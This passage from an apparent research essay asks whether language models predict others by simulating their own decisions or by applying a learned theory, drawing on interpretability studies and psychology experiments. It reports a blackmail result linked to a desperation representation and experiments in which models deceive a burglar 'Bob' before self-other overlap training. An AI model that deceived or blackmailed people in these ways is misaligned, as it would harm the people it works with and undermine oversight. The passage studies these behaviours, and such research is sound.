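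To find out whose emotions the network represents, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues between a human and an AI. They assigned each speaker an emotion separately, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy AI. They then extracted vectors for each speaker's emotion, both during that speaker's own turns and during the other speaker's turns.

The network's vector for the human's anger while the human speaks was very similar to its vector for the AI's anger while the AI speaks. The anger of whoever was not speaking had a different vector, nearly at right angles to the speaker's, and this vector was also much the same for the human and the AI. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the two labels with generic names. The network therefore uses one set of vectors for the current speaker and another for the other speaker, whether the speaker is the user or the Assistant.

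When the Assistant replies to an angry user, the user's anger mostly does not appear along the direction the Assistant's own anger would take, contrary to what one would expect from a simple analogy with mirror neurons. A simulationist can answer that a mindreader has to keep pretend anger separate from her own. The two sets of vectors have the same internal layout, with joy close to excitement and far from grief, so one might be a labelled copy of the other. But a theory that applies to everyone would also produce this layout. Sofroniew and colleagues also think the other-speaker vectors include something of how the present speaker might react, which would make them more than a record of the other person's feelings.

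The main emotion vectors also don't always follow what the person in the text feels. In one test, a user writes that she feels great because she has just taken some Tylenol and all her pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers while the model was still reading her message. The user isn't terrified, since she doesn't know she is in danger. The vector seems to track how alarming the situation is, or how the Assistant is about to respond to it.

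Even a vector that always matched the person's feelings would not show how the network predicts the person's actions from their desperation. The blackmail result shows that the network's representation of desperation can influence the Assistant's behaviour. But the network may have learned from its training text that desperate people do extreme things, and may apply this to the Assistant as it would to any character.

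### What Noor believes and what is true

Zhu, Zhang and Wang looked for beliefs in the same way in an older paper, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). They gave Mistral-7B stories from BigTOM, including the one about Noor and her oat milk, and followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For every attention head, they trained one probe to predict whether Noor would accept the statement and another to predict whether an all-seeing "oracle" would. The probes could predict the oracle's answer from many heads. For Noor's answer, most probes were no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

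Zhu and colleagues then trained a probe on both answers together, which gave them a direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false". They added this direction to the most informative heads while the model answered questions.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

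Random directions had almost no effect. Mistral got better at telling the two kinds of story apart, but DeepSeek mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. In Mistral, the direction also raised accuracy on other tasks, from 30% to 40% at predicting what a character with a false belief would do, and from 22% to 38% at inferring such a character's belief from what she did.

The "self" in the paper's title is the oracle, whose beliefs are the facts of the story. A network needs those facts to continue any narrative, and they have no special connection with the Assistant or its decisions. The direction for "believed but false" also seems very similar to the signal for outdated records that Sahin and colleagues later found, which beliefs partly share with photographs and Python lists. Zhu and colleagues showed that a small model can distinguish what Noor thinks from what is true, which both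 simulation and theory require.

### Training a model to treat Bob as itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained overlap between self and other into their models instead of looking for it. Drawing on research on empathy, they hoped that a model with more overlap would deceive others less. In one brain region involved in empathy, responses to oneself and to other people overlap more in exceptionally altruistic people, and overlap less in people with psychopathic traits when they see pain.

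They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, you plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. They ran the model on both and compared the outputs of the attention heads at one layer:

D = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²

Here *a*ᵢ is an activation from the prompt about yourself, *b*ᵢ is the matching activation from the prompt about Bob, and *n* is the number of such pairs. If D were zero, the layer's activations would be the same for both prompts. Training adjusts the model to make D smaller.

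In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. Both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with a cheap object instead. The last column shows results from a separate task. In that task, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is.

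| Model | Deceives Bob before training | Deceives Bob when told to be honest | Deceives Bob after training | Correct about Bob's belief after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

On MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability, Mistral's score hardly changed, and the other two models, which had scored near nine, lost less than half a point. The models did not always stay honest in new situations. In a story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral's rate of deception fell from 99% to 59%.

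The main result may have a simple explanation. If someone asks which room you would recommend to yourself, the obvious answer is the one with the expensive object. Training the model to process Bob's question in the same way may just carry over that answer, which is also the honest one. When a critic on the forum LessWrong raised this difference between the prompts, Vaiana replied that the authors claimed only to have reduced deception from its original rate, not to have done better than other methods. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which also draws on simulation theory, objects that overlap training rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers have correctly identified which activations represent self and other.

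The burglar task also measures what the Assistant will do rather than what Bob will do. Only the question about Bob's belief tests mindreading, and the training barely changed the answers to it. If the training had merged the models' representations of themselves and Bob in general, the models should have started to report their own beliefs as Bob's. Either the merging was confined to advice about rooms, or the models infer Bob's beliefs using something the training didn't change.

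### One scale of value for several personas

The closest evidence for a shared way of deciding comes from an experiment on preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let it choose which to do. They used the choices to score each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations, which gave them a "preference vector". Adding this vector to the activations at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other moved the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random vector had no effect.

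Gilg and colleagues then had Gemma play other characters, such as Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. His preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). When they applied the Assistant's probe to the activations Gemma produced as Damien, its scores still correlated with his choices at +0.24. A probe that only detected what the Assistant likes should have done worse than chance on him. The Assistant's vector also controlled the choices of all six personas they tried it on, moving the average chance of picking a task from about 5% to 95%.

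Gemma seems to use some of the same machinery to value tasks for very different characters. This supports the idea that a single process is behind every persona, but that idea may not hold for larger models. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into the weights of Qwen 3.5 122B, the Assistant's probe predicted almost nothing about the sadist's choices, and the sadist's probe did no better on the Assistant's choices. They suggest that a smaller model may have to represent its characters' preferences in a shared space, while a larger one can keep them separate.

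Gemma was also playing Damien rather than predicting him, but a user who asks about Mara wants a prediction. A simple extension would be to ask the Assistant which of two tasks Damien would choose, and apply the Assistant's probe to the activations as it works out the answer. If the probe's scores follow Damien's tastes, the network is evaluating the tasks as he would. If they follow the Assistant's tastes and the answer is still right, the network must have reached it another way.

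### Giving and expecting to receive

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares a model's own behaviour with its predictions about others. One of its tests is the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who has no say. The experimenters built one vector from scenarios in which the model decides how altruistic to be, and another from scenarios about whether it expects altruism from others. They then reversed the roles and asked the model how much the other player would give it. The vector for expected altruism changed these predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did. The same was true of forgiveness, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of vector capture "partially distinct" representations.

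This counts only somewhat against a shared process, because a vector designed to control expectations should control them better than one designed for something else. A more important test is whether the vector for the model's own altruism changes its predictions more than a random vector would. Even if it does, the effect might come from the concept of altruism, which both vectors presumably include.

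Models may not run their own decision process even when they predict themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw a test item and predicted how they would behave. A model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour at only 0.24, while the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with that model's behaviour at 0.35. Averaging reduces noise, which gives the other models an advantage, but a model that could try out its own decision should have had a larger advantage.

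Other results are more favourable to simulation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. The researchers who found this attributed it to privileged access to the model's own workings. Another group argued instead that models are better at predicting models that resemble them more, and that each model resembles itself most. Either explanation fits simulation, because a simulation's accuracy depends on how closely the simulator resembles its target.

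### Changing how the Assistant decides

A better test would change how the Assistant weighs its options while leaving its understanding of them alone. The preference vector isn't suitable for this. If it made an offer look more attractive, the model might reason that people accept attractive offers, and a theory-theorist could explain the new prediction. Patience is a better target. A common formula for the present value *V* of a sum *A* that arrives after a delay *D* is

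*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where a larger *k* means more impatience. The experiment could go like this:

1. Give the Assistant many choices of its own between quick small gains and slow large ones, such as a partial fix to a program now or a complete one after hours of work. Find the activations that set how much delay counts, and select them only by their effect on these choices. Otherwise, the researchers might pick out activations because they also affect predictions.
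2. Change those activations until the Assistant clearly prefers the quick fix.
3. With the change still in place, ask what other people will do. For instance, the airline offers Mara $300 today or $450 in six months, and the prompt says nothing about how patient she is.

If *k* is 0.05 per month, the later payment is worth about $346 and Mara should wait for it. If *k* is 0.2, it is worth about $205 and she should take the $300. A network that predicts her choice with the Assistant's decision process should switch from waiting to taking the $300 when *k* rises, while a network with a separate store of knowledge should keep basing its prediction on what it has learned about people who have had a hard year.

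The change might also damage the model more generally, so the researchers should compare it with random changes of the same size and check that the model can still do arithmetic and identify where a photograph shows the food truck. To test whether the change altered a concept, they could ask the model whether six months is a long time, or which of two people is more patient. They could also ask about a computer program that accepts a later payment whenever it is at least 1.4 times the earlier one. The model should still predict that the program will wait for the $450. If it now predicts that the program will take the $300, the change has affected how the model handles delays or sums, and the new prediction about Mara is not evidence of reuse.

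Steering can also push a model towards whichever option it makes more noticeable, and Gilg and colleagues could not fully exclude this for their vector. Asking which offer Mara will turn down would help to detect the problem, because a model merely drawn to the $300 would then wrongly name it as the offer she rejects. The prompt could also say that Mara always waits for the larger sum. On the simulation account, that information should replace the Assistant's own impatience, so steering should change the prediction much less.

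The researchers should run each experiment with and without written reasoning. The prediction might shift only when the model first writes a scene in which Mara reads the airline's email and decides what to do. In that case, the simulation would take place in the text. Mara would have become a persona with a decision to make, and at least in Gemma, personas share some of the mechanisms that produce the Assistant's choices.

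## What the errors reveal

Psychologists studying how people predict each other have relied mostly on mistakes in those predictions, because they can't use a steering vector to change how impatient a person is. Researchers can also study the mistakes language models make, which requires no access to the models' activations.

Suppose human decision-making has a quirk that nobody has noticed. Someone who predicts others by running her own decision-making should still account for the quirk, because she has it too, while someone who relies on a theory should miss it, because the theory leaves it out. If the target lacks the quirk, the simulator should be the one who gets him wrong, because she will predict his behavior as if he had it.

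Stich and Nichols proposed this test in 1992. They called a prediction "cognitively penetrable" if it depends on what the predictor knows about psychology. They argued that ignorance of psychology should cause errors in theory-based predictions but not in simulations.

### The price of a lottery ticket

Their best-known example came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who in 1975 reported selling $1 tickets for a football pool in an office. She let some workers choose their ticket and handed one to the others. When she offered to buy the tickets back a few days later, workers who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen one asked for $8.67.

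When Stich and Nichols described this study to students and asked what would happen, almost nobody expected the difference. Yet the students would presumably have behaved much as the office workers did, so if they had used their own decision-making to simulate the choice, they should have predicted the difference.

Goldman and Paul Harris replied that the students had fed their simulations the wrong inputs. Each office worker had experienced one version of the sale and had kept her ticket for days. The students heard about both versions, one after the other, in a couple of minutes.

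Stich and Nichols thought this was fair, and with two colleagues they ran a stricter version. Thirty people each received a lottery ticket, spent about five minutes judging the grammar of fifteen sentences, and then named a price to sell the ticket back. The average was $1.60 for those who were handed a ticket and $6.29 for those who chose one. The researchers then filmed an actor doing the same procedure, once with a choice of tickets and once without. Each observer watched one film and predicted the man's price. Excluding guesses above $15, the average prediction was $3.47 without a choice and $4.62 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

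Anton Kuehberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues then tried four times to reproduce the original difference between sellers and failed each time. In *Choice or No Choice* (1995), they concluded that the effect depends on an unknown combination of factors and is a poor test of simulation. Nichols, Stich and Leslie replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995) that this didn't matter, because whatever had raised the price in their own study was visible to the observers on film, so a simulator should have picked it up.

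That answer works only if something in the procedure raised the price. With fifteen sellers in each group, the gap between $1.60 and $6.29 may have been partly due to chance, which no simulation could be expected to reproduce. If the procedure had no real effect, the observers who predicted none were right.

Nichols and colleagues had better evidence in a study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Students looked at a mug with their university's logo and estimated the price they would sell it for if they owned it. They then received the mug and a real chance to sell it. One group estimated $3.73 on average but then asked for $5.40. Students who had made no estimate asked for an average of $6.46.

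Here the predictor and the target were the same person, minutes apart, so their decision-making can't have differed. Any error must have come from the inputs, yet imagining that one owns a mug ought to be easy. A simulationist has to say that owning something affects people in a way that imagining owning it doesn't. That may well be true, but it means that simulation fails in a very ordinary case.

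Other quirks are easier to predict. Stich and Nichols had also cited shoppers who tended to prefer the rightmost garment in a row of identical ones. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that this bias appears only in a particular spatial arrangement, and that people can predict it when they have enough detail to imagine the scene properly.

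So the dispute is largely about how closely pretend inputs must match real ones. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols complained that the two always differ, so a determined simulationist can explain away any failure. They asked their opponents to specify in advance which features had to match. They also mentioned a faithful re-enactment of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders people to give what they believe are severe electric shocks. Observers watched the re-enactment, and some played the obedient participant, but they still greatly underestimated how many others would obey.

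Heal found a different weakness in the test. She agreed that ignorance of psychology shouldn't harm a simulation, but argued that a false belief could. Suppose a simulator imagines being in the target's place and decides to turn down a job, but has heard that a close friend of the target expects him to accept. The simulator may then give up her own result, as Stich and Nichols acknowledged in *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. A language model that had learned a false rule about people might likewise override a good simulation. Its use of the rule would then be weaker evidence for theory-theory than it seems, so it is safer to test a model on something it doesn't know.

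### Errors that lean one way

The best-known version of the argument from error is in Saxe (2005), *Against simulation*. Her example is an inner tube shooting out of a spiral waterslide. Many people expect it to keep curving through the air because they have a false theory of motion. Someone who tested the question with a small model slide would also make mistakes, but they would fall on both sides of the true path. Errors that consistently go in one direction therefore suggest that people are using a theory rather than a simulation.

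Her clearest example is an experiment in which a child and an adult see two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow ones. Somebody moves a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child learns that it is green. The child must then say what colour the adult thinks it is.

A child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult doesn't know, or thinks it is red or green. A child who forgot to set aside her own knowledge would say green. The four-year-olds overwhelmingly said red. None said yellow, so they weren't guessing at random. Saxe concludes that they were applying the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

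Adults have rules of their own. They expect other people to reason better than people actually do, which is why Milgram's results were so shocking, but in some situations they expect worse. In one study, husbands and wives said how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriages, and predicted what their spouses would claim. Both took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but each expected the other to be self-serving.

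Saxe accepts that wrong inputs explain some errors, including the "curse of knowledge", in which people assume that others know what they know. But she thinks a simulationist must also explain why the inputs are wrong in these particular ways. If a theory of mind supplies the inputs, the account combines simulation and theory.

In *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, Short and Riggs (2016) try to explain such errors without appealing to a theory. They argue that people who simulate others don't reproduce their biases, because those biases depend on emotions and pressures that the simulator doesn't feel. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 participants gave the strongest shock. Yale students who read a calm description of the experiment predicted that between 0 and 3% would. No experimenter was ordering the students to continue, so their simulations lacked the pressure to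 obey.

This is a good explanation of why people overestimate each other's rationality, because a decision looks more rational when its biases are left out. Short and Riggs think a mismatch in emotion can also explain why people are sometimes too cynical, but that seems less natural, because leaving out a bias should make a husband look fairer than he is, and the wives in the marriage study expected the reverse.

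### Models that expect people to be rational

The wrong-inputs reply is much weaker when both predictor and target are language models. A model's situation consists of text, so a researcher can show the predictor exactly what the target will read. Starting a new conversation each time also ensures that no predictor has seen the other version of the experiment. With human targets, the inputs still differ, because reading about owning a mug is not the same as owning one.

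In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues had leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predict people's choices between gambles. For example, someone might choose between a sure $45 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but many people take the $45. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with a large collection of real choices and found that the models greatly overestimated how consistently people maximise their average winnings.

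Theory-theory can readily explain this error. People overestimate each other's rationality, and the models learned the same mistake, along with the rest of folk psychology, from text that people wrote. A second result supports this explanation. When the models inferred what someone liked from his choices, their conclusions closely matched those of human volunteers, who also tend to assume that choices are rational.

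Simulation theory explains the first result just as well if the models are rational themselves. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are highly rational overall, especially larger ones. A model that would take the gamble, and predicts people's choices from what it would do itself, will expect them to take it too. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to make a model's own choices less rational and see whether it then predicted less rational choices from people.

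Later models treat some players as more rational than others. In 2025 Kyung-Hoon Kim had 28 models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Perfect reasoners who expect the same of each other all pick 0, but real people usually pick much higher numbers. Twenty-one of the models clearly changed their guess depending on the opponent, and they treated humans as less rational than other AIs.

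These models weren't simply projecting their own reasoning onto people. But the game appears in many economics textbooks, so a model may just remember how people play it. That would fit theory-theory, since the model would be using stored information, but it would show very little about how the same model predicts Mara.

### Centaur

Some researchers have tried to give a model human quirks directly. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that they trained further on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task. Binz and colleagues present it as a model that captures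 human cognition.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, among those who disagreed, pointed out that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some of the tasks with a command to always give one particular response. Anyone who understood the new instructions would have followed them, but Centaur often kept giving the answers people had given to the original task. It seemed to be relying on statistical patterns in the remaining text.

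A defender can say that Centaur was trained to predict people in ordinary experiments, where nobody had received such a strange order. That seems a reasonable defence of its usefulness, but it is less convincing as a claim about cognition, because a model of how people think should also work when the task changes in a way people would notice at once.

Centaur resembles the chess network that learned to predict club players from their games. It shows human quirks because it was trained on records of them, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it decides as people do or stores information about their decisions. A more revealing experiment would remove every task that shows one quirk, such as the endowment effect, from the training data. If the model still predicted the quirk, it might have learned a way of deciding from the other tasks that produces it. But the quirk could also have come from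 the original Llama, whose training data probably covered the endowment effect and much of the rest of psychology.

### Projecting oneself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default kind of simulation is also the crudest, which treats everyone else as just like oneself. To avoid this, a simulator must keep her own beliefs and preferences out of the process. Because that takes effort, simulation theory predicts egocentric errors.

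People often make errors when they predict what others will do. In an experiment that Short and Riggs discuss, researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Students who agreed estimated that 60% of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 27%. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect.

Language models make egocentric errors too, as GPT-4 did when it answered false-belief questions directly. In 2024 Junhyuk Choi and colleagues reported a false consensus effect in chat models, which tended to overestimate how many people would share their opinions.

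But a model can overestimate agreement without projecting its own opinions. Both its opinions and its estimates of what people think come largely from text that people wrote. If one view is overrepresented in that text, the model may adopt it and also overestimate its popularity, without either causing the other. Researchers could check by training on the Assistant's own answers to change its opinion, then asking it again how many people agree.

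Projecting one's own beliefs onto others is also compatible with theory-theory. Stich and Nichols imagine Nichols predicting whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died in office. The prediction depends on whether Stich knows that Al Gore is vice-president, which the two have never discussed. Nichols would naturally assume that Stich knows what Nichols himself knows. Someone predicting from a theory needs a default like this too, because no theory of reasoning lists everything each person believes. Projecting a quirk in how one decides is therefore better evidence of simulation than projecting a fact one knows.

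The opposite error is also possible. In *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) asked GPT-4-Turbo to decide whether another AI would benefit from extra instructions before a test, and to write them only if they were needed. The test asks why characters in short stories say things that aren't literally true, and GPT-4-Turbo gets nearly perfect scores on it. In half of the comparisons, the prompt added that the test-taker was an exact copy of GPT-4-Turbo.

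The model wrote instructions in all 250 trials with an unidentified test-taker and all 250 with a copy of itself. They averaged 2,918 characters for the unidentified test-taker and 3,049 for the copy. Another copy, acting as referee, agreed that the instructions would help. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the model failed to understand what its copy already knew.

If GPT-4-Turbo had worked through the test internally and attributed the result to its copy, it should not have offered the copy help. But the experiment is only weak evidence against simulation, because a chat model usually helps when asked whether it can, whatever it expects to happen without its help. Instructions might also help a model use knowledge it already has, as the rules about who knows what seem to have done for GPT-3.5. It would have been simpler to ask GPT-4-Turbo what score its copy would get.

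### Predicting oneself

If a model can run its own decision-making off-line, it should be especially good at predicting itself. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. They trained the first model to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second letter of its reply to a prompt would be. They trained the second model on the first one's actual behaviour, so that both had seen the same kind of evidence, and tested both on new questions.

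Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. After being trained on Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time.

Binder and colleagues tested whether the first model had only memorized more facts about itself. They took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further to change its behaviour, without teaching it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour about 35% of the time and its old behaviour about 22% of the time. Memorized facts would have been out of date, so the model seems to have drawn on the changed process itself. But the advantage held only for fairly simple questions and disappeared for longer pieces of writing.

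In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues found other evidence for self-access. They trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as which flat or holiday to pick, using randomly generated weights, so that ceiling height might count for a lot and a view for little. Although the training contained only choices, the model could report fairly accurately, when asked, how much weight it gave to each feature.

Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such access in the same year. They asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's, but they didn't. In *Strangers to Themselves*, other models' averaged predictions beat a model's own, which also suggests that models lack this access.

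The results may be compatible. Binder's and Plunkett's groups mostly studied models with extra training, while Song and colleagues asked models without extra training to describe their knowledge of language. Models may be able to learn to consult their own decision process even if they don't normally do so. Resemblance could also explain Binder's result, since GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways.

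A genuine self-prediction advantage would show that a model can run part of its decision-making without acting on it, which simulation requires. Ana can predict her own move this way without pretending anything, but to predict her opponent's she also has to pretend to be in the opponent's position. A model might therefore consult its own decision-making to predict itself and rely on a theory to predict everyone else. Many people can do this in a restaurant, predicting their own order from their appetite and a diabetic friend's order from what they know about diabetes.

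A researcher could easily test the extra step by taking a model that predicts itself well and having it predict a different model. If the first model simulates the second, its wrong predictions should tend to match what it would have done itself.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers train a chat model on thousands of hotel bookings until it usually books the hotel whose price ends in a 7 when two hotels are equally good. The original model has no such preference. The training data contain only the bookings, with no description of the preference. The numbers below are invented.

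The trained model picks a hotel whose price ends in 7 over an equally good one 80% of the time, and the original model does so 50% of the time. Both models then predict the choices of two targets, a separate copy of the trained model and a separate copy of the original. The prompt describes each target only as "another AI that is booking a hotel" and shows the hotels the target will see. The table shows how often each model predicts that each target will choose the hotel whose price ends in 7.

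| | Trained model predicts trained copy | Trained model predicts original | Original predicts trained copy | Original predicts original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the target really does | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Simulation | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Theory that leaves out the habit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Theory that includes the habit | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A simulator with the habit predicts the trained copy exactly but overestimates the original by 30 points. A theorist with the same habit, but no information about it, predicts the original correctly and underestimates the trained copy by 30 points. Telling the simulator that the original was trained differently wouldn't help much, because it can't remove the habit from its prediction without information about the habit.

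The important comparison is between the two predictors on the same target. The trained model's accuracy on its own copy would be misleading by itself, since two of the three accounts predict a perfect score. Simulation predicts a difference of 30 points between the predictors, and both theories predict none. A real experiment would probably give something in between. If the trained model predicted 65% for both targets and the original predicted 50%, the difference would be 15 points, half of what pure simulation predicts. The model might simulate in half of the cases, or it might always start from its own choice and then move partway towards its prediction for AIs in general.

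The trained model might also just pick prices ending in 7, whatever the question. As in the patience experiment, researchers could check for this by asking it which option the target will reject.

Text that describes the habit would confound the experiment. If the models had read an article about AIs and prices ending in 7, a theorist would predict the habit without having it, as the last row shows, and the trained model's predictions would look exactly like simulation. If the original model had read the same article, it would also predict 80%, which would reveal that the models were using theory. But if the researchers had used articles about the habit to train it into only one model, simulation and theory would predict the same four numbers.

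The classic human examples are now of little use for testing models, because Langer's tickets, the mugs and Milgram's shocks all appear in psychology textbooks, along with the argument about what they show. A model that predicts $8.67 for Langer's tickets may be recalling the published figure.

Textbooks won't describe an invented habit, but a model trained to have it may still be able to identify it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky options, using examples that never mentioned risk-taking. When asked to describe themselves, the models used words such as "bold". A model trained on the hotel bookings might similarly infer that it favors prices ending in 7 and that other AIs probably do too. It could then reach the simulator's 80% by applying that generalization.
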